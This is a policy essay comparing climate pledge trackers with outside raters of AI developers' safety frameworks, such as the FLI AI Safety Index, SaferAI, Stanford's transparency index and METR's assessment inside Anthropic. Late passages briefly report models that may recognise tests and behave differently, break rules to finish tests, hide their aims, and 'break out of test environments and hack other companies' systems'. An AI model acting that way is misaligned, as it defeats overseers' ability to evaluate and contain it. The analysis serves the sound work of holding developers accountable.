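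The PRIMAP Equity tool avoids much of it. It applies one set of emissions data to every calculation and scores countries on past emissions, capacity to act and potential to cut. It then repeats the calculation many times with random weights for these criteria, so a user can take the median of the results without the overlap problem. It is probably the better technical basis for a legal standard, but it is less neutral than it looks, because treating every mix of the criteria as equally plausible is also a moral position. Its developers described the method but did not release the tool to the public, so an opposing party could not have rerun it. They also work at Climate Analytics, which co-runs the CAT, and the Potsdam Institute, its former partner, so the tool would hardly reassure a government that distrusted the CAT.

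Neither method can establish which temperature limit and probability the law requires. In 2021 the German Constitutional Court took both from an official body, the German Advisory Council on the Environment, which had calculated a national emissions budget for a 67% chance of staying below 1.75°C, based on equal emissions per person. The judges used the budget in their reasoning but ordered legislators only to set targets for the years after 2030. Emissions under the draft law that followed would have exceeded the budget by almost a quarter.

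Fair share ratings look more promising as evidence to which a government must respond. The Dutch judges treated the 25% target roughly this way, since the state could have justified a smaller cut but failed to. A court could accept that the CAT's range is debatable and still ask a government which study it prefers, and whether the world would stay within the temperature goal if every country chose a study equally favourable to itself.

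### Tracker figures in UN decisions

At UN climate conferences, governments negotiate the wording of each decision and adopt it by consensus, so any of them can object to a number. They have nevertheless described the shortfall in their own pledges several times:

| Conference | Effect of the pledges, as governments described it |
|---|---|
| Paris, 2015 | 55 Gt of emissions in 2030, compared with 40 Gt for staying below 2°C |
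| Glasgow, 2021 | Emissions 13.7% above the 2010 level in 2030 |
| Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | Emissions 0.3% below the 2019 level in 2030 |
| Dubai, 2023 | Emissions 2% below the 2019 level in 2030, and warming of 2.1–2.8°C |
| Belém, 2025 | Warming of 2.3–2.5°C |

All the emissions figures come from the UN secretariat's synthesis of the pledges. The outlook improved by two to three percentage points between Glasgow and Sharm el-Sheikh. The figures appear to show a 14-point improvement mostly because the base year changed from 2010 to 2019. Emissions in 2019 were 11–12% higher than in 2010, so the Glasgow figure is only about 2% above the 2019 level.

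In Glasgow, governments noted the secretariat's finding "with serious concern" and asked one another to strengthen their 2030 targets by the end of 2022. This is the clearest example of negotiators acting on a tracker's figure, but few governments then strengthened their targets. UNEP estimated in its 2022 report that the pledges made since Glasgow would reduce emissions in 2030 by 0.5 GtCO2e, or less than 1%.

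The Dubai decision concluded the first global stocktake, the treaty's review of collective progress. The officials who led its technical discussions had reported a gap of 20.3–23.9 GtCO2e in 2030 between emissions under the pledges and emissions consistent with 1.5°C. Governments left that figure out of the decision but included everything needed to calculate it. They wrote that the pledges would cut emissions by 2% from 2019 levels, and that 1.5°C with no or limited overshoot required a 43% cut. The difference is 41% of 2019 emissions, or about 22–23 GtCO2e.

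Negotiators also had some choice among warming figures. In Dubai and Belém, they described the current outlook using projections that assume every country keeps its pledge, and contrasted it with the 4°C or so that some researchers had projected before the Paris Agreement. The range in the Belém decision matches UNEP's range for pledges that year, but UNEP's figure for current policies was 2.8°C. Readers of the decision could easily mistake its range for the warming expected under current policies.

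None of these decisions includes a list of countries whose pledges fall short. Governments could hardly adopt one by consensus, because each country on the list would have to agree to it. Consensus can fail even on whether to endorse general science. In Katowice in 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C and would agree only to "note" it.

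### The failed pact in Antalya

The Antalya conference of November 2026 ended without an overall political decision, which is where that year's figures would naturally have appeared. The Turkish and Australian presidency proposed an "Antalya Pact", but Carbon Brief reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Many developing countries were also unhappy with it because of the lack of progress on finance.

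Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, put most of the blame on the EU. They write for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and rely partly on unnamed sources in the negotiations. In their account, the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels, and claimed that 130 countries supported a roadmap for it. The African Group, the Arab Group and other blocs, with more than 100 members between them, did not support the roadmap. Several of their negotiators insisted that a consensus decision should leave out voluntary initiatives such as this one. In both accounts, the pact failed because of disagreements over what to do and how to pay for it, and neither describes a dispute about the trackers' numbers.

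Another failure in Antalya affects the trackers more directly. According to Chatterjee and Kung, governments could not agree on guidance about the features of NDCs, or on the programme meant to raise ambition before 2030. Under the conference's draft rules, both items go automatically onto the next session's agenda. With clear common features, analysts would need fewer assumptions to convert pledges into tonnes of emissions. For at least another year, governments can keep writing pledges that are hard to compare and then cite the uncertainty in the trackers' results.

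### How governments react to a bad grade

Governments tend to cite favorable assessments and attack unfavorable ones. India did both in 2022. In June, the Environmental Performance Index, produced by researchers at Yale and Columbia, ranked India last of 180 countries. The index includes projected emissions, and the environment ministry rejected it, saying that some indicators rested on surmises and unscientific methods. In November, the Climate Change Performance Index placed India eighth. Its publishers leave the first three places empty, so the power ministry announced that India was among the world's top five.

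The ministry's complaint in June was partly justified. The researchers had projected emissions in 2050 by extending the trend of the previous ten years, a method that is harsh on a growing economy and doesn't account for new policy. But governments may raise valid objections like this only when the result is bad for them.

Before the Antalya conference, Mark Carney's government said that Canada was on track to meet its commitments under the Paris Agreement. A former environment minister disputed this, as did international think tanks in two reports, according to *Ex-Minister, International Think Tanks Scorch Carney Government's Climate Performance* (Beer, 2026). There is no official ruling on who is right, so voters have to decide whom to believe, and opposition politicians and journalists can use the outside reports to question the government.

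The US request that UNEP delete its data on the United States went further than any of these responses because it targeted the publication itself. The request also suggests that officials thought people read the report and that its figures might do some damage.

Cases where a government changed a pledge because of a rating are much harder to document. Ministers rarely admit to such a motive, and a stronger target usually has several causes, such as elections, cheaper technology and pressure from trading partners. A target that rose after a bad grade may therefore have risen for other reasons.

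### Do ratings change what states do?

Research on other subjects gives some reason to think that ratings can influence governments. The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied the US government's annual report on human trafficking, which grades other countries' efforts to stop it. In *Politics by Number* (2015), they found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once included in the report, and also when placed on its watch list. With Rush Doshi, they later found that governments changed business regulations in response to the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. Officials in some countries aimed for a higher rank and reorganised their work around that goal.

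A grade can embarrass officials in front of their peers, give opponents at home an argument, or influence investors and donors. Climate Action Tracker (CAT) grades can do all of these to some extent, but with less force than some other ratings, because little money depends directly on them. The United States can withhold aid from countries with the lowest trafficking grade, and companies looked at the World Bank's Doing Business ranking when they chose where to invest.

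Governments also have to do very different things in the two cases. A parliament can pass a law against trafficking in a year at modest cost, whereas meeting a 1.5°C target means replacing power stations, cars and heating systems over decades. If climate ratings have an effect, they will probably change the wording of pledges first, because wording is easy to change. India's 2022 target improved one of the country's grades, although existing policies were already enough to meet the target.

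The World Bank ended its Doing Business ranking in 2021, after investigators found that staff had altered data in ways that favoured China and other countries. Governments had begun to care enough about the ranking to lobby for a better place in it. A tracker that gained comparable influence would face the same pressure. Its staff would then need protection from funders and governments, though they may not need it today.

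Comparable evidence for climate pledges is scarce. In November 2026, after 17 years of assessments, the Climate Action Tracker (CAT) concluded that the round of 2035 pledges had not meaningfully improved the outlook. Pledges might still have been weaker without the assessments, but there is no way to observe that. Comparing rated countries with unrated ones helps little, because the CAT deliberately chose the largest emitters.

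Researchers could better test whether ratings lead governments to strengthen their pledges by studying grades that changed for reasons unrelated to the country. When the CAT introduced its new method in September 2021, some governments received a better or worse grade without having done anything. If those with worse grades strengthened their next pledges more than similar countries did, the rating would be a likely cause. With about 40 countries, only a large effect would show up clearly. Even a negative result would help foundations decide whether to pay for more ratings or for something else.

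### Who pays and who reviews

The Climate Action Tracker (CAT) grades the German government, which has also helped to fund it, alongside several foundations. Germany's International Climate Initiative, which finances climate projects in other countries, also offers the CAT's November 2025 update on its website.

The CAT has rated Germany, one of its funders, "Insufficient", and there is no sign that Germany bought itself a good grade. The concern is subtler influence, because a funder benefits from any rule that happens to suit it. Germany provides much of its climate finance as loans, so it benefits, as Japan does, from the CAT's compromise on how to count them. Because the rule is public, critics can recalculate the grade without it. It would also help if the CAT clearly stated beside Germany's rating how much the German government has paid.

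Foundations that fund the CAT support climate action, so they are unlikely to press it to be lenient, but they may prefer a tracker that is severe and gets into the news. The Swiss government's charge of subjectivity is easier to make against a project whose funders and staff want stronger policy. The best defence is results that others can reproduce, and the CAT's rules for combining grades are easier to reproduce than its fair share ranges.

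A steering committee oversees each UNEP Emissions Gap Report, outside experts comment on the drafts, and governments of countries discussed by name can comment on the findings. Those governments can point out mistakes but have no veto, which is why Inger Andersen could refuse the US request. At the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This makes the IPCC slower and more cautious, but a state that has approved a sentence will struggle to call it a subjective hypothesis in court. That is probably a large part of why judges preferred the IPCC in both the Dutch and the Swiss cases.

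Of the three trackers, the UN secretariat has the least freedom but the most success in getting its figures into decisions. Its staff may report that the pledges add up to too little, but they have no mandate to name the governments responsible or to question whether a government will keep its word. Governments could ask it to publish its estimate for each country, but only by consensus, so any government that expected to look bad could block the request.

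## How outside raters score AI developers' safety commitments

AI developers write their own safety pledges too, and several outside raters score them. In 2023, leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights, the files needed to run a copy. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frontier safety frameworks, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research group that has also assessed some developers with access to internal data. In a framework, a developer states which dangerous abilities it tests for, such as help with building biological weapons, and which findings would make it add safeguards or stop. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework.

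Governments have begun to require these frameworks by law. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect how California applies the law to matter well beyond the state. Developers can still limit their exposure to fines by promising little, so someone has to check what the frameworks contain.

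### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades developers twice a year. The newest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies. FLI's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They used company documents, research papers, benchmark results, press reports and a 35-question survey. Some indicators concern promises, such as whether a company signed the Seoul commitments, while others concern conduct or products, such as a company's work for the military or a model's results on safety tests.

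Seven outside experts then graded the evidence. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each expert gave letter grades in the domains they knew best and decided how much each indicator should count. FLI converted the letters to numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

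Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), which both got a C. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. FLI's published results imply that it rounds scores down to the nearest letter grade. A B- starts at 2.7, which Anthropic missed by 0.04. Another quarter of a point in a single domain would have earned it a B- and made the title of eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) false. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, a change far too small to show that its safety practices had worsened. One passage in FLI's report still lists OpenAI's grade as a C+.

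An average grade can also hide a change that graders considered serious. Anthropic got a C+ for its safety framework in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). By the following summer, it had weakened its pledge to pause development, and one reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet its grade in that domain rose to a B-. The reviewers credited the new framework's detailed thresholds and provisions for outside review, which apparently outweighed the weaker pledge. A new member had also joined the panel, which may explain part of the rise.

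The index's main weakness is that FLI can verify little of what companies report. Its staff have to assume that official documents are truthful, and they leave out some important practices, such as spending to protect model weights, because companies rarely disclose them.

### SaferAI's ratings of risk management

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, avoids part of that problem by grading only what developers have written in their frameworks. Its researchers score each framework on 65 criteria, giving 0% if the developer doesn't mention a practice, 50% if it covers the practice moderately well and 100% if it meets the highest standard. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". One researcher scores the governance criteria and another scores the rest, and then two colleagues review all the scores for consistency.

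The criteria fall into four groups that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A score sheet from July 2025, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) hosts, shows how the numbers combine. Anthropic got 50% for covering known risks and 10% for justifying the ones it left out:

known risks = (50 + 10) ÷ 2 = 30%

Known risks make up 40% of the first group's score and contributed 12 points. The search for unknown risks makes up another 20%, and Anthropic scored zero on it. The rest of the group contributed 16 points, for a group score of 28%. The group counts for a quarter of the overall score, so it added 7 points to Anthropic's total.

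In the latest version of their paper, from early 2026, Stelling and colleagues rate twelve developers. Anthropic scores highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median is 18%, and Cohere scores lowest at 8%. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field. But they also calculate that a developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so most companies could do much better by adopting practices already in use.

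No developer says what probability of severe harm it would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say how likely such harm would have to be before it stopped. No developer sets a measurable target for its safeguards either, for example that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them succeed.

The method gives higher scores to more detailed documents, though detail may not reflect good practice. Amazon scored highest on security measures, at 74%, after describing them over nearly three pages and naming its encryption standards. A competitor with equally strong security but a shorter document would score lower. Stelling and colleagues accept this because they think developers should make such practices public.

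The ratings also go out of date quickly. The paper covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its online ratings in July. Older scores are hard to compare because the team changed its method. In 2024 it counted all public documents, including research papers, but by the time Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered the second round, it counted only frameworks. Google DeepMind's score fell between the first two rounds, but the switch alone would probably have lowered the score of a company that publishes a lot of research.

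### Transparency scores and studies of earlier pledges

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about their models, from training data to the effects on users. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 40. IBM got 95 points, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each got 14.

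Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports a drop in transparency scores, but some of the decline comes from changes to the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team updated the indicators, made several of them stricter and scored xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. Adding two companies that scored 14 points each lowers the average even if every other company discloses as much as before. To measure the real decline, the team would have to score the same companies on the same indicators in both years. A high score also doesn't mean a model is safe, because a company could score well by openly documenting a dangerous model.

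In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about carrying out the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Eleven companies got zero for protecting model weights, but companies have good reason not to publish details of their security, so a score based on public evidence can't show how well any of the eleven protects its models.

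Also in 2023, the British government listed 42 good practices for AI companies, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge compared companies' published policies with the list. The Cambridge team described its work as a rapid review and invited criticism. Amazon got 58%, losing points because it had not committed to outside audits or considered sharing more information with governments. SaferAI now gives Amazon's framework 18%, but it applies the standards of a nuclear plant, which are harder to satisfy than a list drawn up for AI companies, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that Amazon has got worse.

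### Google DeepMind and Meta under three raters

Two companies can rank in a different order depending on who rates them. The table adds a third rating, from AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that separately weights seven areas of safety work.

| Developer | FLI overall, July 2026 | FLI frameworks domain | SaferAI, early 2026 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
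| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | 21% | 5% |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | 16% | 3% |

Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta at FLI and scores four times as much at AI Lab Watch, but it is a point behind at SaferAI. The AI Lab Watch weights explain most of the difference. Testing models for dangerous abilities counts for 27% of the score, and Google DeepMind got 29% in that area where Meta got 1%. Support for safety research counts for 14%, and the two companies got 56% and 28%:

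lead from testing = 0.27 × (29 − 1) = 7.6 points

lead from research = 0.14 × (56 − 28) = 3.9 points

Together these make up 11.5 points of the 16-point gap between the companies. SaferAI's researchers count neither, because they don't look at test results or published research.

Google DeepMind's commitments are also less firm. Stelling and colleagues object to phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They gave Meta 75% for describing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, and Google DeepMind 10% because it refers to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. But Google DeepMind better explains how it would prevent the theft of a dangerous model. The two companies' scores add up to the same total across the first three groups of criteria, so Meta's lead comes entirely from governance, where it has 15% and Google DeepMind 11%.

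Reasonable scorers could disagree by more than the one-point lead. Google DeepMind would have caught up if the scorers had raised about three average criteria by one 25-point step each. The two frameworks are about equally weak, although one company does far more safety work than the other.

FLI's results fit this explanation. Google DeepMind is only one grade step ahead of Meta in FLI's frameworks domain, but four steps ahead in both current harms and information sharing. FLI takes the indicators and much of the evidence for the frameworks domain from SaferAI, but its own panel does the grading. The panel also saw newer frameworks. Its members praised Google DeepMind for tying its security to levels defined by the RAND research institute, and found Meta's treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate.

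A regulator who wants to hold a company to its stated commitments will find SaferAI's scores more useful. An engineer choosing an employer should probably give more weight to the broader ratings, because they also cover what the company does.

### Whether a promise exists, was kept and would be enough

Stelling and colleagues say they check whether a commitment exists, not whether the developer honours it or whether it would work. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. SaferAI's score is based on the promise, not on whether xAI kept it. A developer could also promise to act once its model passes some danger threshold, set the threshold far too high, and still score well for having one.

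The FLI index combines all three questions. Its experts consider whether a company has a framework, whether it has tested its models as it should, and whether its plans could control a system more capable than people. A company can therefore get a C for half keeping strong promises or for fully keeping modest ones. Z.ai and Mistral promised a framework when they signed the Seoul commitments but have not published one. The Future of Life Institute reports that companies without a framework still earned a little credit in that domain for signing relevant commitments, though one reviewer dismissed those signatures as "generic".

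It is harder to judge whether a company kept a commitment when the company can revise it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, no longer contains that unilateral promise. FLI's reviewers describe what remains as a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

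Anthropic argues in its defence that the danger depends on all developers, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. This is a serious argument, since a pause by the most careful company could leave less careful ones in the lead. But every company can make the same argument, and several have. FLI reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pause commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

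The old pledge was less firm than it sounded. Stelling and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2025 policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. The new policy adds regular risk reports, with provisions for outside review. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now promises only to make a good case for releasing a model, and decides for itself what a good case is. Outside review could answer part of that objection if the reviewers are allowed to publish their disagreements.

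A developer that rewrites a pledge before it comes due has not broken it, so a rater who checks only compliance would find nothing wrong. The final version of xAI's framework, published in August 2025, dropped specific danger thresholds that were in the draft. By then, xAI had already released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft thresholds on tests of hacking ability. Raters can catch such changes if they keep old versions and score each revision. Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers publish a log of changes with reasons, which would make this easier.

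A company can also keep a promise that many people would consider inadequate. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes press reports linking Anthropic's technology to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system. He added that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. If he is right, the company kept its promise, and the dispute is about whether human approval is a sufficient safeguard. FLI's reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements" but still gave it the highest grade for current harms, partly because it refused to allow domestic surveillance.

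Some raters test the models themselves rather than assess companies' promises. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that measures how models behave as autonomous agents. Results varied widely and were worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Tests like these can reveal that a safeguard fails even when its written description seems sound, but they can't show what a company would do if its next model turned out to be dangerous.

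### Refusals, weights and conflicts of interest

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered FLI's 2026 survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered earlier editions. The number of replies had not grown since the winter edition, when FLI's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) presented the participation of five companies as a win for transparency.

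Taking part in FLI's survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and companies that refuse also lose the chance to get credit for unpublished policies. Google DeepMind and Meta, for example, have not published a whistleblower policy in full but could supply details through the survey. FLI's experts disagreed about how to interpret missing information. Some saw little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there, though that is weak evidence if employees have no safe way to complain.

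The Stanford team faces a similar ambiguity. Companies that engage with its researchers score higher, perhaps because open companies are more willing to engage, or because engaging helps them learn what to publish. Wan and colleagues can't fully separate these explanations using the scores alone.

A stronger objection applies to another indicator in FLI's index, which gives companies credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. FLI organised that statement itself, so it is partly grading companies on whether they support its campaign. The domain has ten indicators, so the effect on the overall score is probably small, but FLI could easily avoid the suspicion of bias by removing this one.

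The panel's freedom to set its own weights also draws criticism. Two experts can read the same evidence and give different grades because one cares more about hacking and the other about whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the experts disagreed. FLI acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistency, but wants its experts to be able to stress what they consider critical. It could keep that freedom and still publish the range of grades in each domain without names. SaferAI also uses judgement to set its weights, but it publishes them, along with the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so critics can recalculate the results with different weights.

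FLI says it chose panel members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Several of them are also prominent advocates. David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a group that campaigns for regulation. FLI concedes that experts' backgrounds shape their judgements. A panel with other views might well have given higher grades on existential safety, where no company got more than a D+.

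The published scores give a rough idea of how much the panel's concern about extinction lowers the grades. Without that domain, Anthropic's average would rise from 2.66 to about 2.9, a B-, and OpenAI's from 2.28 to about 2.4, but the top four companies would stay in the same order.

Some raters also have financial or professional ties to the companies they rate. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gave FLI $10 million in 2015, though xAI's failing grade suggests that the donation did not make FLI more lenient. Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of the Stanford index, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team states that it had finalised the scores by then and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, and then ranked the company third of twelve with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind.

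SaferAI discloses its work for G42 in footnotes and publishes its reasoning, which lets readers check the score. But a company that gets help from its future rater will naturally write what that rater is looking for. G42 scored 90% for stating how secure its models must be at each level of danger, the highest score of any developer on that criterion. The framework may be that good, and other companies can copy it, but an independent rater would be in a better position to judge its quality.

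## What the climate trackers have that raters of AI developers lack

Disclosure can partly address a conflict of interest like SaferAI's work for G42, but even a rater with no ties to any company would struggle to judge whether a safety commitment is enough. Climate trackers can judge, at least roughly, whether a pledge is enough because they have a temperature goal, a unit of measurement, a model of the climate and plenty of public data. Raters of AI developers have to improvise nearly all of these.

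### No agreed limit on catastrophic risk

Nearly 200 governments have adopted the temperature goal, but they have never agreed on how much risk of an AI catastrophe is tolerable. The commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit left each company to decide how much risk is intolerable.

The temperature goal has gaps too, since it gives no date or probability. Trackers can fill them because the defensible options are similar, such as a 50% or a 66% chance of staying below a limit. For AI, the options differ by factors of hundreds. US nuclear regulators, for example, aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor core below 1 in 10,000 a year. Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction within a decade would conclude that no leading developer can meet such a standard, while someone who considers the danger science fiction would conclude that they all meet it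 already.

People also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in the US Congress that would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, at least a hundred times as much. The two figures serve different purposes, but a rater who holds every company to one standard has to choose a figure, and a company that scores badly can reply that it never accepted that figure. Switzerland, by contrast, had agreed to the temperature goal, even though it could dispute its fair share in Strasbourg.

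### Risks that do not add up in tonnes

A tonne of CO2 has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so analysts can add up pledges. AI developers mostly describe risk in words, which raters can't add up. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment (aims their developers never intended) that it didn't know about. It also judged that safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the models were misaligned in this way.

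The chance of a catastrophe by this route is at most the chance of misalignment times the chance that the safeguards fail. Suppose "somewhat likely" means the safeguards have a 60% chance of working, and so a 40% chance of failing. A reader could reasonably take "very unlikely" to mean a 5% chance of misalignment, which makes the chance of catastrophe at most 2%, or a 0.1% chance, which makes it at most 0.04%, fifty times lower.

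Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" within six months. That could mean the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

Probabilities would be clearer, but they would not add up like tonnes either. If five developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and their failures were independent, the combined chance would be 4.9%:

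1 − 0.99^5 = 0.049

If all five developers used the same flawed training method and would fail together, the combined chance could be as low as 1%. To calculate the combined chance, an analyst would have to know how the developers' failures are related, and nobody has data on that.

Capabilities are easier to put on a common scale. Researchers can compare models by benchmark scores or by the length of the tasks they complete. Such scales show how powerful a model is, but a powerful model with good safeguards may be safer than a weaker one without them. The scales are also becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, and the newest models score near the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of them.

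### No tested model from promises to outcomes

The CAT estimates warming from emissions with an emulator that scientists have checked against measured temperatures and complex climate models. To do the same for AI, an analyst would have to estimate how likely each developer is to follow its framework, what its next models will be able to do, how often safeguards will fail and how often a failure would end in catastrophe. Researchers can measure some of this, for example by counting how many attacks get past a filter. But they can't check an estimate of how often failures would end in catastrophe, because there has been no AI catastrophe to compare it with.

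There have been smaller incidents. Sara Jacobs, a member of Congress, said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Insurers often estimate rare, large losses from frequent, small ones, but this may not work for AI. It works for floods because the same process causes both small and large losses, whereas a model that breaks rules to finish a test reveals little about how a more capable model would behave if it were hiding its aims.

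As a result, nobody can say how much less likely a catastrophe is at a company with a C+ than at one with a D. An "Insufficient" rating from the CAT, by contrast, means that a country's target would lead to 2–3°C of warming if every country followed the same approach.

### Could numerical thresholds or forecasts fill the gap?

Supporters of numerical risk limits can point out that nuclear engineers had seen few meltdowns either, but they calculated the chance of one from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, and regulators set limits on it. SaferAI's researchers have begun similar work on AI. In 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues tested a way to turn models' scores on hacking benchmarks into risk estimates by asking experts how much a model with a given score would help an attacker. Analysts can combine such estimates across the steps of an attack and correct them as better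 data arrive.

This approach is promising for misuse, where the attacker is human and the steps are known. It is weaker for misalignment, because a model, unlike a pump, might behave differently when it is tested. Anthropic lists as a limitation in its August report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Records of pump failures also build up over decades, while developers replace their models every few months.

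Expert forecasts come closer to what a climate tracker produces. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and fell to 0.4% if strong safeguards were also in place. The survey thus estimates the effect of safeguards in a single unit, much as the CAT's scenarios do for pledges.

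It would take a very long time for events to show whether such forecasts are right. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would barely help to decide between the two figures, although one is five times the other. Most participants were wrong about something that researchers could check much sooner. They expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the institute published the survey.

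Experts also disagree widely about AI risk, whereas the CAT's and UNEP's warming estimates differ by tenths of a degree. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

Forecasts could still help a government compare two safeguards, because many of a forecaster's errors would affect both estimates equally. Rating developers would be harder, because forecasters would have to estimate how much safer one company's framework is than another's, and that difference could easily be smaller than the disagreement among the forecasters.

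A limit on capabilities would avoid the need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The SAFE AI Act, a bill before Congress, would let a government testing centre require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds. Such a limit works only if someone can measure how fast capabilities are growing, and METR tried to do that in 2026 with better access than any outside group had before.

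### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Climate trackers work mostly from public data. They can estimate a country's emissions from its inventories, energy statistics and laws, whether or not its government wants to be graded. Much of the evidence about an AI developer exists only inside the company.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of this information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's and let them publish conclusions about what they saw. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.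 METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

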